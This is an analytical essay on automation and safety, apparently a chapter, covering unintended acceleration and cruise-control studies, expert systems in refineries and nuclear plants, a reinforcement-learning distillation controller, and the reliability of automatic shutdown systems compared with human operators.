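The vehicles with shift-locks were newer, so fading publicity could explain part of the drop. Audi's figures avoid this problem because they compare cars that had a shift-lock added after sale with cars that didn't, over the same months. The cars with the added shift-lock had about 60 percent fewer complaints, though their owners may have been more careful. A shift-lock could also help if the car itself lurched forward, because the driver's foot would already be on the brake. But this assumes the brake could hold the car, and the drivers had said it couldn't.

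The Lincoln Town Car allowed a more direct test of the cruise-control theory. Some experts hired by people suing Ford claimed that wiring faults could activate the cruise control in a stationary car. Every Town Car from 1985 on had cruise control, but in the 1988 to 1990 models its valves could not get enough power to work while the car was standing still, even with faulty wiring. If the theory were right, complaints about those models should have been much rarer. NHTSA found 15.1 complaints per 100,000 cars for those models and 13.7 for the design the experts blamed. There were only about 120 Town Car complaints in all, so this comparison could easily miss a fault that caused one in ten of them, but not one that caused most of them.

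Complaint rates are a poor measure of harm, though, because they depend on what drivers believe. In November 1986, *60 Minutes* showed an Audi 5000 whose accelerator went down on its own. A consultant for people suing Audi had made the pedal move by drilling a hole in the transmission and pumping in compressed air, and NHTSA said it had never found a production car with such an arrangement. Complaints about the Audi peaked while network television was covering the problem, and the rate for the 1978 to 1987 models reached 586 per 100,000. A driver who realizes she has hit the wrong pedal seldom complains to the government, but if she has just heard that her car may have a hidden defect, she may blame the car instead.

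Drivers pressed the wrong pedal, but the manufacturers were still partly at fault. The cars with the most complaints had pedals that were easy to confuse because they were close together or felt alike. Some Audis also had a faulty idle control that could push the car forward at up to 0.3 g for less than two seconds, enough to startle a driver into stamping on the wrong pedal. The shift-lock, a design change, worked far better than telling drivers to be careful would have.

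Some critics still reject the finding. Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, argues that it is wrong about the Audi. Safety Research & Strategies' *How Ford Concealed Evidence of Electronically-Caused UA and What it Means Today* says that Ford's field engineers often blamed the cruise-control electronics and that none of their reports blamed the driver. These reports deserve serious consideration, but an engineer inspecting a car after a crash looks for a fault in the car, and replacing a part does not show that it had failed. Later official counts of pedal errors can't settle the dispute either. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, NHTSA sorted later complaints using criteria from the 1989 study, so those counts partly depend on its conclusion.

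Cruise control did sometimes open the throttle fully. Pollard and Sussman found a few verified cases, all in cars already moving at considerable speed. In each one, pressing the brake disengaged the cruise control, and the driver usually stopped without crashing.

### The switch that caught fire

Ford's cruise control did have a dangerous hardware fault, in the switch that turns it off. Ford's *Voluntary Recall Involving Speed Control Deactivation System* explained that brake fluid could leak through the switch into electrical parts and corrode them, and that the switch could then overheat and catch fire. This could happen when cruise control was not in use, and Ford (2006) warned that a fire could start even with the engine off.

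NHTSA's *Speed Control Deactivation Switch* (2007) covers one recall of 3.6 million vehicles. Dealers were to install wiring with a fuse and, until the parts arrived, disconnect the switch in passenger cars. By October 2009 Ford had issued eight recalls for the same switch, covering more than 14 million vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet (2009). Ford's *Speed Control Deactivation Switch Recall (09S09)* covers the last 4.5 million. The company said that most of these vehicles posed no significant risk and that it was recalling them to reassure customers.

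The number of vehicles multiplied by the years they were in use is a better measure of exposure to this fault than miles driven, because a parked car could also burn. In February 2008, Automotive Fleet (2008) reported about 60 complaints of fires since the previous August, when more than 4 million vehicles still needed the repair. If all the complaints came from those vehicles, that is roughly one a year for every 36,000 vehicles. The true rate of fires was probably higher, because not every owner complains to NHTSA. Most of the fires would not have appeared in crash statistics.

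The vehicles shared a defective switch, but they caught fire one at a time, over years, rather than all at once. This gave Ford and NHTSA time to find the cause, and the eight recalls show that they needed much of that time.

### Slower in the simulator, faster on the highway

Drivers use cruise control for many hours without a fault, so its effect on their behavior could matter more than any of these faults. Supporters usually argue that it prevents speed from creeping up, but a common concern is that drivers with less to do pay less attention, as also happens to people who monitor other automated systems.

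Mark Vollrath, Susanne Schleicher and Christhard Gelau studied the effects of cruise control in an experiment with 21 people in a driving simulator. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times* summarizes their results. With conventional or adaptive cruise control, people tended to drive 5 to 10 km/h slower than without it. But they took around 5 seconds longer to respond when they had to slow down for something like a sharp curve. In fog, they drove much faster with adaptive cruise control than without it, perhaps because they trusted the system to detect what they couldn't see.

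A small delay is enough to cancel the benefit of the lower speed. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 83 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and 73 metres from 92.5 km/h. The slower driver stops 10 metres shorter, but her car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. If cruise control delays her reaction by more than that, she needs more room to stop than if she had driven at 100 km/h without it. The 5 seconds can't go directly into this calculation, because a driver can see a curve well in advance and may reasonably wait before slowing. It is still a long delay, though the experimenters had told people to use cruise control as often as possible, so some may have used it where they would normally have turned it off.

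A 2013 French study had 90 drivers make three simulated trips of 120 kilometres each. With cruise control, they braked progressively later, and by the end of the trip they were braking 85 metres later, according to Claims Journal's *Study*. At 130 km/h, the usual limit on French motorways, that is about 2.4 seconds. After 30 minutes, the average driver's self-rated alertness had dropped from "rather awake" to "neither awake nor asleep". Measurements of brain activity and eye movements also showed a slowdown, and drivers aged 18 to 30 were the most affected.

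Speed limiters, which cap the speed but still require the driver to press the accelerator, also made people drowsy. This suggests that some of the fatigue came from the monotony of the trip. Driving in a simulator probably adds to the fatigue, since nobody can get hurt. André Dufour, who carried out the study, did not advise against cruise control, but he said young drivers needed to be especially careful with it.

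In one study on real highways, drivers sped more often with adaptive cruise control, despite the promise that it would reduce speeding. For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering in free flow traffic*, a collaboration between IIHS and MIT, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) lent 40 drivers from the Boston area a Range Rover or a Volvo for about four weeks. Drivers were over the limit 95 percent of the time with adaptive cruise control and 77 percent when they controlled the speed themselves.

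Steadier driving could produce this difference without any increase in average speed. Suppose a driver aims for 3 mph over the limit, and her speed varies around this target with a standard deviation of 4 mph when she controls it by hand. She will be speeding 77 percent of the time. If cruise control reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 mph, she will be speeding 95 percent of the time at the same average speed. But while speeding she would exceed the limit by less, about 3.2 mph on average instead of 4.6. In the study this average rose slightly, so the drivers must have been choosing higher speeds as well, perhaps partly because both cars had buttons that changed the set speed in steps of 5 mph.

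Cruise control holds whatever speed the driver picks, which helps explain why the simulator and highway results differ. It reduces accidental speeding but makes deliberate speeding more consistent. The highway study is better evidence of the speeds drivers choose, although 40 people from one city can't represent all drivers.

IIHS said that the extra speed implied about a 10 percent higher risk of a fatal crash. This figure comes from a formula, not an analysis of crashes. The drivers probably covered too few miles for such an analysis. If each of the 40 drivers covered 1,000 miles, we would expect 0.13 crashes among them at the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

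The calculation starts from roads with a 55-mph limit, where speeding drivers averaged about 8 mph over it and went a little more than 1 mph faster with the systems on. In the power model, a well-known formula of this kind, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed. An increase from 63 to 64 mph then gives:

(64 ÷ 63)⁴ = 1.065

That is 6.5 percent more fatal crashes, and an increase of 1.5 mph would give 10 percent. The institute's figure presumably reflects unrounded speeds or a steeper formula, and it accounts only for speed. Adaptive cruise control also tends to keep a longer gap than most drivers and to respond sooner when the car ahead slows. If this prevented one fatal crash in ten, it would offset the effect of the extra speed, since 1.10 × 0.90 is 0.99. Inattention could increase fatal crashes. IIHS said that future research would have to balance these effects.

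### Counting the crashes

In early 2025, the press reported a Dutch analysis based on crash data instead of a formula. WhichCar attributed it to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. The analysis drew on studies of 28 driver-assistance functions, and cruise control, whether conventional or adaptive, was the only one associated with more crashes. Smith put the increases at 12 percent for conventional cruise control and 1.8 percent for adaptive. The largest study covered 47 million vehicles and 2.4 million crashes, according to CarExpert's *This common safety feature may increase the chance of a car crash*.

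The evidence against adaptive cruise control is weak, even though it supplied the headline of Smith's article. One estimate was an 8 percent increase, while others showed a slight decrease. Because the estimates differ even in direction, the average of 1.8 percent is hard to distinguish from zero. A large number of vehicles reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't correct for any differences between people who own cars with cruise control and those who don't.

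The 12 percent for conventional cruise control may come largely from one source. The same figure appears in the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)* (2024), a study of 692,951 private cars, and the SWOV researchers drew partly on insurers' reports. In the insurers' study, 14.9 percent of the cars had at least one accident between 2015 and 2022. The study's 12 percent is an increase in the odds of an accident, so if 14.9 percent of cars without cruise control had an accident, about 16.4 percent of cars with it would.

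The insurers adjusted for the car's age, weight, power, price and mileage, and for the driver's age, experience and place of residence. But they compared cars that have cruise control with cars that don't, whether or not anyone was using it. Few people use it in city traffic, where many accidents happen. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 accidents happen on the kind of road where drivers turn it on. To raise the total by 12 percent, cruise control would have to more than double the accidents on those roads, from 10 to 22. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the owners differ in some way the insurers didn't adjust for.

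The increase was greater on days with severe weather warnings, according to the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Lane-keeping and Collision Detection reduce crash risk by more than 30 percent*. This also suggests that using cruise control may not have caused the accidents. If it had, we would expect a smaller increase on days when sensible drivers leave it off. Some drivers may have kept it on in storms, which would be dangerous. But people whose cars have cruise control may be more likely to make a long trip in a storm because their work requires it.

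Road type can also make cruise control look safer than it is. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so if people who drive mainly on highways are more likely to buy cruise control, their cars will have fewer crashes even after adjusting for mileage. Comparing a driver's miles with cruise control on and off has the same problem as Tesla's figures, because the driver chooses when to use it.

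In contrast to the Dutch figures, an analysis of US insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute, along with other research, suggests that adaptive cruise control may lower crash risk, according to the institute's affiliate, IIHS. This is plausible because drivers in early on-road studies spent less time close behind the car ahead while the system was active, as SWOV notes. But cars with adaptive cruise control often also have automatic emergency braking, which MITRE, a non-profit research organization, found significantly reduced injury crashes. Unless analysts separate the effects of the two systems, they may credit cruise control with crash reductions that came from automatic braking.

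The European Commission's *Advanced driver assistance systems* (2022) summed up the safety evidence on adaptive cruise control as "conflicting results". SWOV's *Intelligent transport and advanced driver assistance systems (ITS and ADAS)* (2019) warned against expecting a large benefit from systems that manufacturers design mainly for comfort. A convincing study would follow the same drivers on the same highways in similar weather, record when cruise control was on, and count crashes. To detect a 10 percent difference reliably, it would need about 1,700 crashes with cruise control on and as many with it off. Carmakers whose vehicles record this information could supply the data, but a study of 40 volunteers would record far too few crashes.

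Even a small effect of cruise control on ordinary driving would matter more than sudden acceleration. Among the Dutch cars, a 1 percent rise in the share with an accident would mean about 149 more such cars per 100,000. Complaints of sudden acceleration in Town Cars without a shift-lock came to about 15 per 100,000, and cruise control probably caused few of those incidents, if any. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch figures cover up to eight years and include minor accidents, while the complaints cover four years and include some terrible crashes. Still, a worried driver would do better to turn cruise control off in fog, or when she feels drowsy, than to fear that it will cause sudden acceleration.

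## Expert systems in plant operation

While cruise control only regulates a car's speed, a refinery operator has to interpret many readings together, which takes years to learn. In the 1980s companies began to put this knowledge into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to diagnose a situation or choose an action. They hoped these programs would let every shift run the plant the way the plant's best operator did.

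In *Expert System Trains, Advises Process Operators*, Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues (1990) explained why Chevron wanted an expert system at its refinery in Richmond, California. Operators' results differ measurably because their length of service differs, and the results of whole crews differ too. The control strategy often changes with the shift, so production, quality and costs vary. Chevron's prototype, OPAS, which the engineers compared to a football team's playbook, was meant to store the best operators' know-how and make it available to whoever was on duty.

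### From readings to advice

Robert Uhrig explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Enhance the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* that an expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them. Engineers can therefore change a rule without rewriting the rest of the system.

Imagine a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat, and a pump that circulates cooling water around it. An experienced operator might give the engineers three rules:

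1. If the tank is hot and the water flow is low, the cooling has failed.
2. If the cooling has failed and the pump pressure is low, the pump has stopped, so start the standby pump.
3. If the cooling has failed and the pump pressure is normal, the pipe is blocked, so open the bypass.

One night the sensors read 96°C, 20 litres a minute and 0.4 bar. The program turns these numbers into words, using limits the operator has supplied. Anything above 90°C is hot, a flow below 50 litres a minute is low, and so is a pressure below 2 bar. The hot tank and the low flow match rule 1, so the program adds the fact that the cooling has failed. This fact and the low pressure match rule 2, so the program advises the operator to start the standby pump. If she asks why, it lists the two rules.

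Working from the readings to a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, such as a stopped pump, and checks whether the readings support it.

OPAS went from readings to advice more directly. Touchstone and colleagues illustrate it with a catalytic cracker, a unit that uses a catalyst to break up heavy oil. Carbon builds up on the catalyst, and a regenerator burns it off. Four readings show how well the carbon is burning: the oxygen, the carbon dioxide, the carbon left on the catalyst and the temperature. The program describes each reading in a word, producing a pattern such as "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi", and searches its files for advice that an expert has stored under that pattern. These four readings alone can produce 60 patterns. If nobody has stored advice for the current pattern, the program reports this.

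The operator sees the advice only on request and decides whether to follow it. Most expert systems in nuclear plants worked this way too, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the report of a 1988 meeting in Vienna. The report ruled out using expert systems to overrule people or fully replace them. A few programs, which the report treats separately, applied their rules directly to the plant.

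The cement industry had already gone further. In 1982, Holmblad and Østergaard, of the Danish engineering company F.L. Smidth, published a controller that ran a cement kiln with rules like those its operators used. Blue Circle, a British cement company, helped to develop a rule-based kiln controller called LINKman. The Danish controller used fuzzy logic, in which a reading can match two descriptions to different degrees. Suppose a kiln temperature counts as 60 percent low and 40 percent normal. One rule adds 3 percent more fuel when the temperature is low, and another leaves the fuel unchanged when it is normal. The controller adds 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 percent. This avoids a sudden change of action when a reading crosses a limit, such as the one between 89.9°C and 90.1°C in the tank example.

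Kilns also have an unusually clear measure of performance, the fuel burned per ton. But saving fuel does not prove that a controller prevents accidents, and the two goals can conflict if the cheapest way to run a plant also brings it closer to its limits.

### As good as the best, or better than usual

The claim that an expert system is as good as the best operator needs a different test from the claim that it makes the plant run better than it usually does, but people who promote these systems tend to confuse the two. Engineers could test the first claim by giving the program and the best operator the same plant situations and asking specialists to grade the answers without knowing which came from whom. To test the second, they would have to compare the plant's results with and without the program.

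A program can easily pass one test and fail the other. The port's automatic crane, for instance, was worse than the best operator but would still have reduced dropped loads. A program that perfectly reproduces the best operator's decisions will change nothing if the crews ignore it, or if the crews' results differed because of the weather or the raw material rather than skill.

It may also be hard to tell who the best operator is. Suppose five crews are equally good and their monthly results vary only by chance, following a bell curve. The top crew's result will, on average, be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. An engineer who interviews that crew and copies its habits will be copying habits that did not cause its lead. The next month the crew will probably fall toward the average, and anyone comparing the program with the crew's record month will conclude that the program has failed.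 The remedy is to rank the crews over many months, under similar conditions, before taking rules from any of them.

Chevron allowed for a broader meaning of "best", in which the knowledge in OPAS could come from one person or from several veterans, process engineers and refinery planners together. A system built on their combined knowledge might give better advice than any single operator, but it would be harder to test against the best human because no one person has all that knowledge.

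Sometimes the realistic alternative to an expert system is having no expert present. Uhrig describes a program called CRAW, short for "Clone of Rawley", which copied the knowledge of Rawley, a specialist in detecting damaged fuel at a test reactor in Hanford, Washington. The reactor needed a quick diagnosis at any hour, and Rawley could not always be there. Even if CRAW were much less accurate than Rawley, it could still be far better than waiting for him until morning. One could check this by comparing its diagnoses with what the night crew would have done alone.

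### With the program and without it

Chevron's engineers expected steadier production but had no measurements to report. They had built and checked a working version for a section of the plant that separates light gases, but had not yet formally put it into service. It ran on a Macintosh, in a program meant for beginners, and was too slow to monitor the whole section, so it could monitor only the part the operator had chosen to display. This limits how much it could have improved safety, because an operator who has missed a problem may well be looking at the wrong part of the plant.

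Nuclear plants had little more experience with expert systems. Experts at the IAEA meeting counted about 40 applications, and most of the countries committed to the technology were still building prototypes. The experts therefore scored possible uses from 0 to 4 for benefits and achievability, giving risk reduction double weight, and acknowledged that the scores were subjective. Such scores can help to decide what to build first, but they are not evidence that any program has reduced risk.

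Uhrig reports a few trials of expert systems. One, REALM, classified emergencies at the Indian Point 2 plant in New York. The US nuclear regulator's guidance on classifying emergencies ran to about 20 pages, and staff might have to apply it before they knew what had happened. REALM "performed well" alongside the normal procedures in two emergency drills. That is encouraging, but two drills are very few, and we can't tell from that phrase whether the program was quicker or more accurate than the staff. Uhrig also calls GenAID, a generator diagnosis program by Westinghouse and Texas Utilities, an effective tool for reducing errors of judgment. He gives no error rate from before or after its introduction, so this is closer to a supplier's claim than to a measurement.

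Controlled experiments are more informative. An American project tested an aid called a response tree, which showed operators the ways to get cooling water into a reactor when equipment had failed. The IAEA report describes the tree for a test reactor in Idaho, whose cooling system had four sources of water, two pumps and three places to inject the water, along with connecting pipes and heat exchangers. The complete tree contained 144 workable combinations.

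Some combinations were better than others, because some of the water was less clean and one connection required somebody to leave the control room and go down to the containment basement. The researchers discussed these differences with the reactor's operators, turned the answers into rules, and numbered the combinations from most to least desirable. During a fault, the operator could rule out every combination that needed a broken part and choose the remaining one with the lowest number.

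In 1983 researchers asked 28 reactor operators to line up such a system and stop a rise in temperature in a simulated reactor. According to *Response tree evaluation*, the aid did not improve their performance. This result deserves attention because the aid contained good operators' own priorities and was designed for exactly this task. But the experiment was small and could have missed a modest but worthwhile benefit. If half of the operators had the aid, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, roughly the gap between an average operator and one who does better than five out of six colleagues. In a second report with the same main title, Nelson and Blackman (1985) describe a further experiment with trained operators and an improved, automated version of the aid, so the 1983 result applies to an early design.

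In a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, operators diagnosed faults on a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor, with or without DISKET, a rule-based system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that DISKET improved their diagnoses. Operators with the program followed a direct, narrow line of inquiry, while the others searched much more broadly.

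A narrow search saves time when the program is right, but it may cause operators to miss a fault that the rules don't cover. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose operators with the program correctly diagnose 95 percent of the faults covered by its rules and 40 percent of other faults, while operators without it diagnose 80 and 70 percent. If one fault in ten is outside the rules, the program raises the overall success rate from 79 to 89.5 percent. But suppose that missing one of those unfamiliar faults does ten times as much harm as missing a familiar one. Expected harm per fault, counting a missed familiar fault as 1, is then:

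With the program: 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.645

Without it: 0.9 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.48

The program makes the operators right more often but the plant more dangerous. With these figures, it reduces harm only if missing an unfamiliar fault is less than 4.5 times as bad as missing a familiar one. The Halden result shows only that an experiment should include faults the rules don't cover, because testing only covered faults would reveal the program's benefit but not its harm. It doesn't show that such programs make real plants more dangerous.

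*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* raises the concern that operators with an advisory program may have too little to do, if they merely follow its advice, or too much, because they have one more system to understand and check. The researchers compared a group using such a program with a control group on a simulated nuclear plant, and the aided operators did better in at least some situations. A short experiment is unlikely to show the full effect of having too little or too much to do, because boredom, loss of skill and familiarity with the program all take months to develop.

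A plant's results could improve after it installs an expert system even if nobody uses the program, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. To write the rules, operators and engineers have to discuss how they run the plant, and they may discover that two crews have been doing opposite things. Uhrig thinks that what people learn in this process may matter at least as much as the finished program. A good experiment would give one group of crews the program and another group the same rules on paper.

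Refineries and chemical companies were still setting ambitious targets a decade later. Process Engineering's *Send for an EXPERT* (2000) reported that a consortium including BP, Honeywell and Texaco had $20 million to develop a system that would detect problems before they set off floods of alarms. The consortium aimed to reduce "preventable" process upsets by 90 percent. The effect on total upsets would depend on how many counted as preventable. If experts consider 40 percent preventable, reaching the goal would cut the total by 36 percent. If they decide which upsets were preventable only after the system has been running, they may be tempted to leave out those it missed.

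### Faults the rules don't cover

*Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) summarized how such programs can fail, drawing on *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a British report by a working party of the Council for Science and Society. The information in the program may be wrong, or its rules unreliable. The user may understand a term differently from the program's designers. The program may mishandle an unexpected input. The people affected may not share the values built into its advice. In *Book reviews*, J. A. G. Hawkins noted that the report had little to offer industry directly, since most of its examples came from fields such as law, finance and health. The cooling tank shows how several of these failures could arise in a plant.

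A program with good rules can still give bad advice if a sensor is faulty. Suppose the pump stops, but the pressure gauge is stuck at 3 bar. The program applies rule 3 and advises the operator to open the bypass. Opening it does nothing, because no pump is pushing water through it. If the flow meter sticks at a normal value instead, rule 1 never applies and the program gives no advice while the tank overheats.

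The same faulty gauge would also mislead an operator who relied on it, so a bad sensor alone doesn't show that the human is safer. But she might notice that the pump had gone quiet, or send somebody to look at it. The IAEA recommended checking how sensitive a program is to measurement errors and failed sensors. A fair comparison should give operators the same broken gauge, along with the other clues they would have in the plant.

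The July 1990 RISKS Digest issue that summarized the British report also includes a real example from outside industry. An automatic radio service in Chicago used sensors under the highways to tell drivers where traffic was heavy. The sensors detected only moving cars, so when traffic stopped completely, the computer treated the road as empty. Mark Draughn, who described the service, said this was fairly rare and that he liked the service a lot. Another contributor was amused that anyone could like a system that was completely wrong in the worst conditions. Drivers may well save time overall by using the service, but that average hides its failures when they need it most.

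Rules also go out of date. If engineers replace the pump in the example with a model that never exceeds 1.8 bar, the program will classify the new pump's normal pressure as low. The next time the pipe is blocked, it will wrongly diagnose a pump fault. Experienced operators can carry an old habit over to new equipment too, but they usually know that the pump has changed, while the program will use the old rule until someone updates it.

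Chevron's answer was to make OPAS easy to change. An operator who found that a piece of advice had a bad side effect could add a warning, and anyone who met a situation the program didn't cover could write advice for it. These additions would keep the program up to date, but they weaken the claim that it contains the best operator's practice, because after a few years it might contain the practice of whoever wrote the most. A veteran would have to review the additions, but veterans were in short supply, which was partly why the refinery wanted the program.

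New rules can also conflict with old ones. Uhrig describes a program of about 250 rules for emergency procedures at a Taiwanese nuclear plant. With 250 rules, there are 31,125 pairs that could contradict each other. Checking every situation is even harder, because ten readings with three possible descriptions each can form 59,049 combinations, and each further reading triples the number. According to the IAEA report, there was no known definite solution to this problem. The report recommended dividing the knowledge into parts small enough to test completely, then testing how the parts work together. This is sensible, but the most dangerous faults in a plant may be the ones that cross from one part to another.

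A correct answer can arrive too late. The IAEA warned that an expert system may respond very slowly to a task that is within its scope but far from its average use. It therefore wanted developers to report the best and worst response times as well as the average. If a tank is overheating, a program that usually answers in one second but takes ten minutes in an unusual emergency may be worse than a person who always takes one minute.

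A program that recognized situations it could not handle could at least warn the operator. OPAS could do this when it had no stored advice for a pattern, but not when a new fault happened to produce a familiar pattern. Uhrig lists the limited ability to recognize such situations, along with the lack of common sense, among the concerns of nuclear regulators. People are not always good at this either, and a confident veteran may mistake a new fault for an old one. An experiment could measure how often programs and people make this mistake by including a few faults that only look familiar.

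BNFL, the British nuclear fuel company, used a program to help operators identify faults at its fuel plant near Preston. According to Process Engineering, it compared current data with a database of past faults and showed the operator the closest matches in order of probability. If nothing matched, the operator could enter the new fault and its solution. The program would improve as operators added faults, but they would still have to solve each new kind of fault without it the first time. If relying on the program for familiar faults gives them less practice, they may become worse at solving new ones.

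### Following bad advice

Keeping a person in charge protects the plant only if the person sometimes rejects the program's advice. An explanation of how the program reached its conclusion is supposed to help with this. One reviewer of the British report, also in *Book reviews*, thought that few users would be able to evaluate the reasoning, and that seeing it would only make the program look more correct. In the example with the stuck gauge, the explanation would be logical (the cooling has failed and the pressure is normal, so the pipe is blocked), but it would give the operator no reason to suspect the gauge. A display of the reading itself, with a note of when somebody last checked the gauge, would help her more.

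According to the computer scientist Brian Randell's summary in the RISKS Digest, the British working party concluded that such programs should complement workers instead of replacing them. It also wanted suppliers to insure themselves against claims for damages. The insurance is a good idea, partly because an insurer would want to see a record of failures. The advice about workers is reasonable where program and operator make different mistakes. But if a program is right more often than the operator and she overrules it at random, the combination will be worse than the program alone.

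Regulators could also prevent a program from improving on ordinary practice. In a paper printed with the IAEA report, Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst proposed that an expert system in a nuclear plant should recommend the same actions as the plant's written emergency procedures. This would protect operators from strange advice during an accident, but the program would also repeat any error in the procedures. It could make weaker crews more consistent, but it could not pass on a veteran's better method until someone approved a change to the procedure. The three wanted to keep the operator in control because people can use their own knowledge when something unexpected happens. They made an exception for safety systems that have to act immediately, such as an emergency shutdown.

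### Control without an expert's rules

Newer controllers can learn without rules from an operator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. It gradually chooses actions that lead to high scores more often. The program is not limited to what the best operator knows, but it depends on how well the simulator represents the plant and on what the score rewards.

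Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced in 2022 that a controller of this kind had run part of a JSR chemical plant for 35 days in a row. The controller operated valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked well enough. In 2023 Yokogawa and JSR reported that the plant had adopted the controller permanently and that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

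The controller was compared with how this plant's operators had normally run the column, which is the right baseline for claiming that the plant has improved. The comparison doesn't show that the controller beat the best operators. A skilled operator might have saved much of the same steam, and a rule-based adviser might have helped the others do so. The figures also come from companies with an interest in the result, and they measure energy use, not safety.

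Thirty-five days is a short trial for judging safety. If nothing dangerous happened in those 840 hours, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate of dangerous events of one per 280 hours. A full year without one would lower the bound to one per 2,920 hours, or about four months of continuous running. Plant managers would expect far better from human operators. The controller may also be far safer than these bounds, but showing this would require testing it against rare faults in a simulator and comparing its responses with those of operators facing the same faults.

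## Automatic shutdown systems and plant operators

Few plants would leave an emergency shutdown to a controller that is still learning or to a person who has no time to think. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), a guide for designers, reports that fully automatic equipment protects the safety limits of nuclear plants in almost all cases.

This protection differs from a plant's ordinary control. A pressure controller on a chemical vessel works constantly, like cruise control, adjusting a valve to keep the pressure near a set value. The protection system may go years without acting. If the pressure crosses a limit, the system trips, meaning it closes the valve that feeds the vessel or opens a breaker that cuts power to a heater. The plant then stays in that safe state until somebody resets the system. In many reactors, the breakers supply power to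 magnets that hold the control rods above the core. If the breakers open or the power fails, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that protection systems should be sufficiently independent of control systems. This usually means separate sensors, wiring, logic and valves. Otherwise, a fault that raises the pressure in a vessel could also disable the equipment that should stop the rise.

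Sensors can miss a dangerous pressure or report one that isn't there. Designers often install several and make them vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real danger, and once in ten years gives a false alarm that lasts a day:

| The system trips if danger is reported by | Chance of missing a real danger | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
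| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 6,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is a good compromise, but these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If one failure in 20 disables all three sensors at once, that adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing the danger, which is more than the 1 in 3,400 in the table.

### One scale for people and machines

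Safety engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. A stuck valve may go unnoticed until the next test. If faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test the valve every *T* years, a fault will on average have been present for half the interval by the time they find it. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation:

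average probability of failure on demand = λ × *T* ÷ 2

A valve that sticks once in 50 years has a failure rate λ of 0.02 per year. If it is tested every year, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. If the same valve is tested every five years, the probability is 0.05.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts protection systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are:

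| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The standard also sets requirements for design, software and maintenance at each level, so a good failure rate alone doesn't earn a SIL.

An operator who responds to an alarm can be rated on the same scale. HSE typically assumes a 0.1 chance that the operator will fail to act correctly, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim 0.01, but no better. A typical operator therefore only just reaches the lowest SIL. This figure covers one task, often done under pressure, and doesn't measure how well the operator runs the plant the rest of the time.

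The plant's own records would be the best source for a human error probability, but emergencies are too rare to provide enough data. If an alarm sounds once every ten years, operators would have to respond correctly 29 times in a row, over nearly three centuries, to show with 95 percent confidence that they fail less than one time in ten. The substitutes Chambers lists include records from similar plants, published figures and prediction methods such as HEART.

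HEART starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and increases it for bad conditions. For a routine, well-practised task the basic figure is 0.02, and a severe shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who thinks that 40 percent of this effect applies would calculate:

0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.10

If the analyst had chosen 10 percent, the answer would be 0.04. The method makes the analyst's judgment explicit, but the result still depends on it. Chambers, who assessed such studies for HSE, found that companies tended to be optimistic about human reliability and rarely analysed the operator's task step by step.

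Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, reviewed simulator tests in which American reactor crews omitted about 5 percent of required actions. This rate falls between HSE's two figures but measures something slightly different, because a crew can omit one action and still bring the plant to safety. In 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands early in an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Automation is more reliable than human operators in all of these sources, but how much more depends heavily on which human figure an analyst uses.

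### Too much pressure once in ten years

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the vessel will burst unless somebody or something intervenes. This rate is realistic, since HSE doesn't let companies claim that an ordinary controller fails dangerously more rarely than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

An operator with a failure probability of 0.1 reduces the frequency of bursts from 0.1 a year to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year. An automatic trip with a failure probability of 0.01 reduces it to 0.001 a year. If the vessel has both, it bursts only when both fail. If they fail independently, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

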